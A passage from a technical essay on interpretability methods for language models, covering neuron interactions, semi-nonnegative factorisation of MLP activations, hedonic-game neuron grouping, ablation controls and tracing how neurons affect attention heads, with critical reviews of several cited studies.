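| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| C | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.98 |
| Small neurons | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.80 |
| Total | 3.4 | 6.2 | 3.40 |

The losses from single removals add up to 6.2, although the activation is only 3.4, because removing either A or the small neurons turns the feature off. Shapley values avoid this double counting and always add up to the correct total. The interaction between A and the small neurons is 3.4 + 3.4 − 3.4 = 3.4. It is positive because the feature is active only when both are present, so removing the second has no further effect once the first is gone.

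If earlier layers add 1.0 to the score, the activation is 4.4. Removing either A or the small neurons alone now leaves the feature on and lowers the activation by 2.0. Removing both turns the feature off and lowers the activation by 4.4, so the interaction is −0.4. A and the small neurons were both necessary before, but now they partly back each other up, even though the neurons themselves haven't changed.

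If removing a group of neurons together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, the group therefore has a negative interaction, and its members are closer to substitutes than partners. The 24 addition features in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal mattered only when the main features were also missing may be an example. A search for neurons that depend on one another should look for positive interactions, at least when removal lowers the quantity of interest.

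Normalisation also creates interactions between neurons. Suppose the stream contains only the outputs of two neurons, which write perpendicular vectors of length 3 and 4. The stream then has length 5. If a later layer divides the stream by its length and reads along the first vector, the readout is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the second neuron raises the readout to 1, even though that neuron writes nothing in the direction being read. Later attention heads and MLPs add many more non-linear steps, so the interaction between two neurons depends on where in the model we measure it.

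### Factorising a layer's activations

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) finds co-active neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. They recorded the activations on a set of texts in a matrix H, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as a product:

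H ≈ G Y, with every entry of Y at least zero

Each of the k columns of G gives every neuron's weight in one group, and Y gives each group's activity on each token. Training alternates between updating G and Y to reduce the squared error. It also makes the groups sparse by setting all but the largest weights in each column of G to zero, keeping a fixed percentage.

The entries of Y cannot be negative, so the method can only build each token's activations by adding groups together. The weights in G can be negative because neuron activations can be. For example, with three neurons and two groups, g_1 = (2, 1, 0) and g_2 = (0, 1, 1), a token with activations (4, 3, 1) contains the first group at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. The middle neuron belongs to both groups, so a clustering method that assigns each neuron to one cluster could not represent them.

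The output weights turn a group into a direction in the stream, W_out g_i, which is the weighted sum of its members' output weights. This connects the groups to a known feature. If e is the feature's encoder direction and y_i is group i's strength on a token, the MLP's part of the feature's score is approximately

Σ_i y_i (e · W_out g_i)

Suppose the three neurons' output weights have dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 with e. The first group then adds 1.5 per unit of strength, and the second adds nothing because its two members cancel. The token's score is 2 × 1.5 = 3, which equals the sum of the three write contributions, 2 + 1.5 − 0.5. The neurons in the second group are active together, but their combined output doesn't write this feature.

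### How good are the groups?

To test whether the groups respond to recognisable concepts, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each group from the texts that activate it most. They then generated five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones, and measured how closely the model's activations matched the group on each set. In the layers shown, over 75% of groups matched the fitting sentences better. That share was comparable to the result for published SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and higher than for SAEs trained on the same activations with the same number of features. But a group with a meaningless description would pass about half the time, so 75% is a modest result.

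They also tested steering by adding each group's direction to the stream while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. SNMF did better than the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

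This comparison is less informative because Shafran and colleagues used all 100 groups from a small factorisation but sampled 100 features at random from much larger SAE dictionaries. A small set of groups is likely to cover broader concepts, which may be easier to express in a short text. For later layers, they also based each description on the tokens that the direction promotes, so finding that the direction steers the model towards its description is partly circular, though this applies to all the methods. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the group in this way.

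The experiment on days of the week gives more direct evidence about groups. Shafran and colleagues found neurons shared by the groups for all seven days, and others exclusive to one day. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised every day's score by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying a day's exclusive neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. Tuesday's exclusive neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered every other day by at least 2.2. They therefore select their day mostly by suppressing the others, and a list of only the neurons that raise "Tuesday" would miss much of this suppression.

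All the factorisations were small, with fewer than 500 groups each, far fewer than a layer has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise describes SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but says there are few systematic comparisons at large scale.

### Using the groups to erase knowledge

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) used SNMF to remove a model's knowledge of a topic, such as Harry Potter, from its weights. They found neuron groups related to the topic and removed the groups' directions from the MLP weights. They compared this with CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress SAE features, and RMU, which steers the model's representations of the topic towards random vectors. They also combined each method with EMBER, which edits the embeddings of related tokens using a different sparse factorisation. The table gives accuracy on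 multiple-choice questions with four options, so chance is 25%. Erasure should lower accuracy on the topic and preserve it on similar topics.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, erased topic | Gemma-2-2B, similar topics | Llama-3.1-8B, erased topic | Llama-3.1-8B, similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNMF | 43.7% | 69.9% | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 22.8% | 78.0% |
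| SNMF with EMBER | 37.7% | 77.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% |

Despite its advantage in steering, SNMF on its own removed less knowledge than the SAE-based method in both models and did slightly more damage to similar topics.

Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned the erased models on a few paragraphs about the topic to see how much knowledge returned. In Llama, accuracy recovered to only 35% after erasure by the combination with EMBER, compared with 70–76% for the earlier methods. Adding EMBER to CRISP and RMU reduced their recovered accuracy by 31–33%, which would still leave it above 35%. The neuron groups may therefore account for part of the advantage, but most of it seems to come from editing the embeddings.

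### Treating neurons as players in a game

To find interacting neurons, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026), in *Hedonic Neurons*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B to give a single score to a search query and a document. In one task, the score measured relevance, as in a reranker, which reorders search results. In the other two, it was a simple statistic, either the share of query terms that appear in the document or how often those terms appear relative to the document's length. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small low-rank update, and applied it only to the MLPs in layers 7 to 14.

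They then divided each layer's neurons into groups using one of two affinity scores for pairs of neurons. Orthogonal co-activation (OCA) is the correlation between two neurons' activations, reduced if their output weights are similar:

OCA_ij = (1 − |cos(w_i, w_j)|) × corr(a_i, a_j)

This favours neurons that are active together but write different directions, which is the opposite of what is needed to find co-writers. In practice the first factor matters little, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01. Pairwise ablation synergy (PAS) is the interaction I_ij, averaged over inputs. Chowdhury and colleagues remove a neuron by resetting its weights to their values before fine-tuning, and approximate the interaction with second derivatives.

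A hedonic game is one in which each player's payoff depends only on who else is in its group. Here a neuron's payoff is its average affinity with its three best partners in the group, called its choice set. The algorithm, PAC-Top-Cover, works as follows:

1. Sample a large number of small candidate groups at random, each with 2 to 10 neurons.
2. For each neuron, find the sampled group that gives it the highest payoff, and draw arrows from the neuron to its three best partners there.
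3. Find a set of neurons that can all reach one another along the arrows and have no arrows leading out of the set. Make this set a group.
4. Remove its members and repeat until every neuron has a group.

A candidate group "blocks" the division if all its members would have higher payoffs in it than in their current groups. With the settings used, the algorithm's stability guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, it finds a division that a randomly sampled candidate has at most a 10% chance of blocking.

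This is a weak guarantee. If the affinities were independent random numbers, dividing the layer at random into groups of 30 would satisfy it. Each neuron's best three partners would come from 29 in its own group but from at most nine in a sampled candidate, and a candidate blocks the division only if all its members would do better. By a rough calculation, at most about 1% of candidates would block the random division.

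The groups still did much better than the alternatives in the reported tests. The ranges in the first two rows of the table cover the three tasks and the three models. Those in the last row cover the three tasks, using averages over the models.

| Measure | PAS groups | OCA groups | Clustering | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance lost by resetting one group | 0.10–0.17 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 |
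| Best match with a known search statistic (R²) | 0.55–0.67 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Predicting the target from group activations (R²) | 0.42–0.47 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.08–0.12 |

The random groups had the same sizes as the hedonic ones, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Chowdhury and colleagues also matched groups between consecutive layers. The share with no counterpart in the next layer ranged from 47% to 78% and exceeded half in 62 of 63 comparisons, while at most 12% of groups persisted. The researchers conclude that later MLPs mostly filter and refine features.

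### Does the method measure interactions?

The score that Chowdhury and colleagues define for PAS cannot have any interactions. A footnote says that they take the stream immediately after the layer's MLP and apply a fixed linear readout copied from the model's final scoring head:

ℓ(x) = w · x_next + b

Resetting one neuron changes only that neuron's activation and output weights, so the changes from two neurons add exactly. The interaction is therefore zero for every pair, as is the second derivative in the approximation, and all pairs would tie in the algorithm. Yet an appendix reports a ratio of total interaction to total single-neuron effects of 0.81 to 0.89 for the PAS groups, and 0.41 to 0.53 even for random groups.

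The experiments must therefore have used a different score from the one in the paper. The code may apply the model's final normalisation before the readout, which would create interactions. Chowdhury and colleagues have released their code, so others can check this. If normalisation is the cause, the interactions may partly reflect how neurons change the size of the stream, which is less interesting than neurons computing something together.

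The sign of PAS is also unclear. In their September preprint, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) defined PAS with a minus sign, so a high score meant that removing neurons together lowered performance by more than the sum of single removals. The preprint's appendix evaluated the groups with the opposite sign, so the algorithm should have selected groups that did badly in the evaluation. The 2026 version uses the same sign in both places. Where removal lowers performance, a positive value now means that joint removal lowers it by less than the sum, but the text still describes a larger drop. The 2026 version also changes the appendix's definition from zeroing neurons to resetting them. The results in the main tables and the interaction table did not change, so it is unclear which definitions produced them.

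The matching between layers has a similar problem. In the preprint, the formula uses a neuron's number to select a column of the next layer's input matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, that matrix has 4,096 columns, one for each stream dimension, but the neurons are numbered up to 14,336. The 2026 version redefines the index as a stream dimension and says in a footnote that in practice the researchers first added up each group's output in the stream. That method would be sensible, but the printed formula still sums over the group's members, and it weights each stream dimension by the average size of the whole stream there rather than by what the group wrote.

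Even with a correct formula, a group that "disappears" may not have lost its feature. A group gets this label when no single group in the next layer receives a large share of its output, which could happen because many groups read it. The feature also stays in the residual stream, where later layers can read it. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections limit this analysis, which they call exploratory.

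The three-model comparison is also questionable. For every task and pair of layers, Pythia's percentages of groups that persist, split or disappear are within one percentage point of the average of Mistral's and Llama's, and about two-thirds are within 0.1 points. Separate measurements of three models would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the Pythia figures shouldn't count as independent evidence until someone reproduces them.

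Some of the models also seem not to have learned their tasks. The share of query terms in a document lies between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. After fine-tuning, Mistral's error on this task was 10.94 and Llama's was 0.52. On the term-frequency task, which has the same range by the paper's definition, the errors were 22.23 and 4.49. Resetting a PAS group raised Mistral's error on that task by only 0.12. Unless the targets were on a different scale, these groups can't tell us much about how a model computes the statistic. (The main text gives three epochs of training, while the appendix with these errors gives 0.3.)

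The relevance task is more convincing, because fine-tuning raised NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, from 0.18 to about 0.75 in all three models. But resetting a single PAS group reportedly lowered the score by 0.14 to 0.17, about a quarter or more of the total gain, and each layer had roughly 500 groups with at least two members. If this were the average drop across all of them, the separate losses in one layer would add up to over 100 times the gain. The figure more likely comes from a selection of important groups, in which case the comparison depends on whether the baselines were selected in the same way, which the paper doesn't specify.

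An appendix reports a test on a small network without attention that recognises handwritten digits. Resetting an average PAS group of about eight units reduced accuracy by 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for the better clustering method and 0.18 for random groups. On average, 86% of the images that activated a PAS group most strongly showed the same digit, compared with 52% for the better clustering method. However, these units are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden neurons of the MLP.

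There is some evidence that affinity scores can find groups of neurons that matter to a model's task, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not establish that the neurons in each group interact. The groups also come from models fine-tuned for ranking, and the researchers did not connect them to specific features in the residual stream.

### Choosing a method for one known feature

When the target is one known feature, we start with its write contributions. For neurons in a single layer, these determine the effect of removing any group, so we do not need to search for interactions. We subtract the sum of the group's contributions from the feature's score and apply the threshold. To find the smallest group whose removal turns the feature off on a given token, we remove the largest positive contributors one by one until the score reaches the threshold. The exceptions are again TopK SAEs and models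 that normalise the MLP's output.

SNMF is useful if different neurons write the feature in different texts. We can run it on the activations and rank the groups by e · W_out g_i, but the groups will mostly reflect whatever else the layer does. A better version would factorise the write contributions, using only tokens on which the feature is active. Each group would then consist of neurons that write this feature on the same tokens. Shafran and colleagues did not test this version.

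Interaction scores are worth computing when the outcome is measured downstream of the feature's score, such as a change in a later head's attention or the model's answer. The rest of the model then has to run after each removal. Testing every pair among the 50 largest contributors takes 1,276 runs per text, including the intact model and the single removals, which is feasible without an algorithm for dividing up the whole layer. For larger sets, we can estimate Shapley values by adding neurons in randomly sampled orders. If we want to explain a behaviour and don't know of a relevant feature, it is better to start with the gradient attribution that Arora and colleagues used to find small neuron circuits.

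## How does one check the whole path from neurons to feature to keys and values?

Measuring write contributions connects neurons to a feature, and projecting the feature's decoder direction connects the feature to a head's keys and values. The two results can't simply be joined, because the head receives everything in the residual stream, including each neuron's whole output vector, and the feature may describe only part of that vector.

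### From a neuron to a head

Take neuron j in one layer and a head in a later layer. The neuron adds a_j w_j to the stream at token s, and this vector is still part of the sum when the head reads it. With the fixed parts of the normalisation merged into W_K and the factor r_s held at its actual value, the key is

k_s = W_K x_s / r_s + constant

The key therefore contains the term a_j W_K w_j / r_s. Its dot product with the query at token t gives the neuron's part of the attention score:

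key part = a_j (q_tᵀ W_K w_j) / (r_s √d_head)

In the same way, the value contains a_j W_V w_j / r_s. The head multiplies this by the attention weight A_ts and the output matrix W_O, and a later feature with encoder direction e′ takes the dot product with the result. The neuron's part of what the head moves to that feature is

value part = A_ts a_j (e′ᵀ W_O W_V w_j) / r_s

A neuron at the attending token t can also change the score through the query:

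query part = a_j (k_sᵀ W_Q w_j) / (r_t √d_head)

(Rotary embedding inserts its rotation between the query and the key, as before.)

The key and value parts are write contributions with a different direction in place of e_i. That direction is u = W_Kᵀ q_t for the key, which is the direction the query picks out at the source token, and g = (W_O W_V)ᵀ e′ for the value. After computing u and g for a pair of tokens, we need only one dot product per neuron for each direction.

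The formulas cover the direct path through the residual stream. Any layers between the neuron and the head may also respond to the neuron's output and pass on its effect in another form.

### When the main writer draws no attention

Two neurons, N1 and N2, write a feature to a three-dimensional stream. The feature's encoder and decoder directions are both (0.6, 0.8, 0). To keep the numbers simple, let r_s and √d_head equal 1.

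| | N1 | N2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Activation | 3 | 4 | |
| Contribution to the feature | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Contribution to the attention score, with u = (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Contribution to the moved content before weighting by attention, with g = (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

N2 writes 64% of the feature but contributes nothing to the attention score. The feature vector is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), and the query uses only the first component, so the feature adds 3 to the score. Multiplying this contribution by N2's share of the feature would wrongly attribute 0.64 × 3 = 1.92 of the score to N2.

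The three rankings would agree if every neuron's output weights were multiples of the decoder direction. The more the neurons write in other directions, the less we can learn about keys and values from a ranking by write contribution, so we have to compute the key and value parts separately.

### A neuron that turns down a head

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron that changes attention, apparently through the query. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend to something. For many heads, this is the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which opens every text. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement that Llama 3 405B places almost 80% of its attention on BOS.

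*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) measured the output of heads in GPT-2 medium when they attend to BOS. In the median head, the norm of this output was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to BOS nearly turns the head off. If the attention on BOS rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other tokens keep their relative weights, their contribution falls to a fifth of what it was.

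To find neurons that control how much a head attends to BOS, the researchers computed w_jᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS for each neuron, with w_j scaled to length 1. This is the query part without the activation and the scaling factors. For head 0 in layer 5, neuron 3594 scored highest in layer 4. The researchers removed its contribution at the current token from that head's input only, and compared the results with a normal run. Removing a positive activation reduced the attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output, so the neuron weakens the head's output when its activation is positive.

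The deletion also affected the current token's own key and value, so it doesn't fully isolate the query. The researchers didn't compare this effect with the neuron's other effects, so we don't know whether changing attention is its main role. The change in attention may also matter little for the model's predictions. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads with high attention to BOS consistently had minimal impact. But such a head could still be important on the few tokens where it attends to something else.

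### Removing the group along one path at a time

The key and value parts predict what should happen when we remove a group of neurons. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) used targeted ablations of the query, key and value pathways in a two-layer model without MLPs. The following steps apply the same idea to neurons:

1. Choose the neurons and the head on one set of texts and test them on another. Record the feature's score, the head's attention weights and its output along e′.
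2. Subtract the group's write, Σ_j a_j w_j, from the whole stream at token s, immediately after the MLP. Run the rest of the model and repeat the three measurements.
3. Restore the stream and subtract the same vector only from the input to the head's key projection. Recompute the softmax. The feature's score in the stream stays the same, so any change in attention comes through the keys.
4. Restore the keys and subtract the vector only from the input to the value projection. The attention weights stay the same, and the output along e′ should fall by the sum of the value parts.
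5. Repeat step 2, then add back the lost part of the feature, Δz_i d_i, to the key input alone. If the attention returns to normal, the feature is enough to explain the effect on the keys. If it doesn't, something else that the neurons write was also responsible.

The table shows the results for N1 and N2 when one other token competes for attention. That token has a score of 0 and a value with no component along e′. The normalisation factor stays fixed.

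| Removed | Feature's score | Attention to the token | Output along e′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Both neurons, whole stream | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both neurons, key input only | 5.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Both neurons, value input only | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| N1, whole stream | 3.2 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| N2, whole stream | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0 |

If we removed both neurons from the whole stream and measured only the output, we would learn nothing about the keys, because the output is zero wherever the head attends. Removing both neurons from only the keys lowers the output from 3.8 to 2.0. The drops from the separate key and value removals don't sum to the total drop, because the attention weight multiplies the value.

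If the head is several layers later, the effect in step 2 also includes the responses of the layers in between, which steps 3 and 4 leave unchanged. A large effect in step 2 and none in steps 3 and 4 means the group acts on the head indirectly or through its queries.

### Controls for size and for the replacement value

Removing any large vector from the stream may change a head's attention, so we need to compare the group with random groups from the same layer whose combined write is equally long on the same tokens. Matching the number of neurons isn't enough. If ten neurons each write a vector of length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.5, their sum has length 7.4. Ten neurons with perpendicular outputs give only 3.2, and matching the group would take 55 of them. We could instead scale up a smaller random group, though this may use activations that never occur naturally.

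*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses controls of this kind in a vision model. The controls match the real removal in norm and position but are unrelated to what the removed block computed. One version keeps the size of every coordinate and changes only the signs, which would also be easy to do with what a group of neurons writes.

We should also remove each neuron alone and then the group without its strongest member. If one neuron accounts for the whole change in attention, as N1 does in the example, there is no evidence that the group acts on the keys together.

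Setting activations to zero and setting them to their mean can amount to very different interventions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put both on one scale. They compare two matched texts, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron has activation a on the text we are testing and a′ on the other, replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

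A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the texts, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the other text. Suppose the activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to the mean of 3 gives a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 for the true statement, beyond the complete reversal at −1. For the false statement it gives +3, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove.

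Mean ablation is safer than zero ablation for a neuron that is active on most text, but setting the neuron to its mean over a whole dataset still changes its activation by different amounts in different pairs of texts. The cleanest option is to match texts with and without the feature and set each neuron to the midpoint of its two activations. Zero ablation is then a useful second test. If only zero ablation changes the attention, the head depends on the neurons' usual level of activity but may not depend on their response to this feature.

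### Features from earlier layers and changes in scale

Earlier layers may already have written the feature. If they contribute 3 to a feature score of 5, removing the neurons that contribute the other 2 may leave enough for the head to behave normally, even if attention depends on the feature. The best tokens to start with are those on which the feature would be inactive without this MLP. We can find them by encoding the stream with and without the MLP's output. On other tokens, removing the whole feature from the keys shows the most that attention could change if the feature alone were responsible.

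The normalisation factor can also create an effect where there is no direct path, as it did earlier for N1 and N2, whose outputs are perpendicular. Removing N2 shrinks the factor, so the query reads more of what N1 wrote, even though N2 writes nothing along u. We can run every removal twice, once with r_s fixed and once with r_s recomputed. The run with r_s fixed tests the formulas, and the difference between the two runs is the effect of scale.

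### Later components that compensate

When researchers remove one component, later ones often make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured it on 1,209 prompts by adding up the changes in later components' direct effects on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for individual heads across ordinary training text, but described it as imperfect, noisy and very different from head to head.

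We can adapt the first measurement to a feature. For every component c between the neurons and the head, we compare its output o_c before and after the removal:

compensation = Σ_c e_i · (o_c after − o_c before)

If the sum is positive, later components have written some of the feature back. This can happen in step 2, but not in steps 3 and 4 if we measure the chosen head's own attention and output, because no component acts between the removal and the measurement. Later components can still compensate for the removal in steps 3 and 4, which can hide its effect on the model's final answer.

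This compensation can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Three heads called name movers help to write the right name. Removing them lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so these heads carried some of the repair. The further drop was only about half of the increase in their direct contribution, perhaps because other components compensated for the freezing.

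To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head's ablation effect grows when the main heads are removed. This score separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth. Removing the 16 best-matched sets instead of the main heads gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit, where the score's rank agreement with measured repair was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

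Ahmad and colleagues examined the question at the level of neurons, using four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was a single neuron, number 11065 in layer 18. The researchers changed these core neurons by different amounts and measured 81 later neurons and other directions. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the size of the change, and 52 of these grew as the core signal weakened.

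Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 neurons counterweights. Many already opposed the core neurons in the intact model. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B-it went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal. On this account, an existing opposing effect shrinks along with the signal it opposes, and nothing new switches on to repair the damage.

The straight lines support this account over one in which backups stay inactive until the main signal is lost. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. But the study covers one task and one answer position, and the researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew gradually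 as they removed more of the name movers, but this doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

Ahmad and colleagues note that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, but in their own tests normalisation explained at most 4.5% of self-repair. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factors, the AUC for finding backups rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so normalisation didn't produce their result either.

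For a group of neurons, it makes sense to repeat step 2 with a quarter, half and three-quarters of their write removed, and again with later components frozen at their original outputs. The frozen run gives the direct effect, and the difference between the runs shows how much later components compensate. These studies measured answers, so it is still unclear how often models restore a feature or a head's attention to it. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of restored attention when they changed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads.

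### The part of the stream that no feature explains

The SAE's error ε also passes through the key projection and adds q_tᵀ W_K ε / (r_s √d_head) to the score. The neuron formulas have no such error term, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write, plus a constant bias. The error arises when we attribute the neurons' effect on the score to the feature.

The example shows how tracking only the feature can mislead. With all neurons in place, the feature reconstructs the stream exactly and contributes 3 to the attention score. Without N2, the stream is (3, 0, 0), the feature's activation is 1.8, and the SAE reconstructs the stream as (1.08, 1.44, 0). The feature now contributes only 1.08 to the score and the error contributes the other 1.92, so the score is still 3. A researcher who tracked only the feature would wrongly report that removing N2 lowered the score by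 64%.

For each removal, we should therefore report how much of the change in the score comes from the target feature, from other features and from the error. If most of it comes from the error, the neurons may affect the head mainly through something other than the feature. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* similarly reports how much of the attention score its components leave unexplained.

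### Methods that trace features through both kinds of layer

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to cover the whole path. The method replaces GPT-2 small's MLPs with transcoders, uses SAEs to describe what attention layers write, and holds the attention weights fixed. Each feature's activation is then a ReLU of a weighted sum of earlier features' activations. A single backward pass gives each feature's contribution to a later one, and the method stops following any feature whose contribution falls below a threshold.

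Ge and colleagues traced a feature in the second attention layer's output that is active inside square brackets. Its main source was a feature for the opening bracket in the first MLP's output. On average, 83.8% of this contribution passed through one head. A feature for the closing bracket reduced the activation through the same head. At one token, the opening bracket contributed 314% of the final activation, which shows how much the contributions in such a graph can cancel each other out.

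The graph doesn't show why the head attends to the brackets. Ge and colleagues traced this separately by splitting the attention score into pairs of features, and found that the head attends to brackets whatever the current token is. They also removed the SAE errors from the graph because they couldn't explain them. They point out that the method avoids self-repair because it needs no ablation. This helps when describing a normal run, but it means the contributions don't predict what happens after an ablation. The graph also uses transcoder features in place of neurons, so it doesn't identify the neurons involved.

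Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to describe where information moves and what moves in one step. Their multitoken transcoder measures a feature at the source token, moves it with a mixture of the heads' attention patterns, and writes it at the destination:

output_t = Σ_f d_f Σ_s (Σ_h ℓ_fh A^h_ts) z_f(s)

Here ℓ_fh is a learned weight for feature f and head h. The sum over heads includes an extra pattern in which each token attends only to itself, so the transcoder can also imitate an MLP. The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

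They also trained SAEs on the values of two layers together, which needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. Both results are preliminary, but they suggest that multiple heads, and even multiple layers, move a feature together. Removing a group's write from the keys of a single head may therefore have little effect even if attention as a whole depends on it, so the check should also include sets of heads.

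A multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it cannot explain them. To explain these patterns, Jermyn and colleagues trained pairs of query and key features to reproduce a head's attention. About a thousand features related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reproduced attention, but the researchers struggled to match the original patterns with few active features.

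Kamath and colleagues came closest to a complete account at the level of features. They used an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so any link between features in adjacent layers splits into what attention heads move, what the MLP computes, and what the stream carries forward. Without these intermediate features, the number of possible chains of heads would grow exponentially with the distance between layers. Head loadings show which heads carry a link, and QK attribution shows which feature pairs make those heads attend.

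They used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. On the query side, the researchers strengthened a feature for "red" and weakened one for "yellow". The attention of both sets shifted as predicted, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They also studied how the model recognises 1945 as the year the Second World War ended. They identified some of the features involved, but SAE errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

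The MLP part of each link is the weak point for checking the whole path. Because Kamath and colleagues use SAEs instead of transcoders, they have to approximate the MLP around the current text, and the result may not apply to other texts. Their method also doesn't identify the neurons. Write contributions could cover the step from neurons to feature, since they divide the MLP's effect on a feature exactly among its neurons. Only the step that activates those neurons would then need an approximation.
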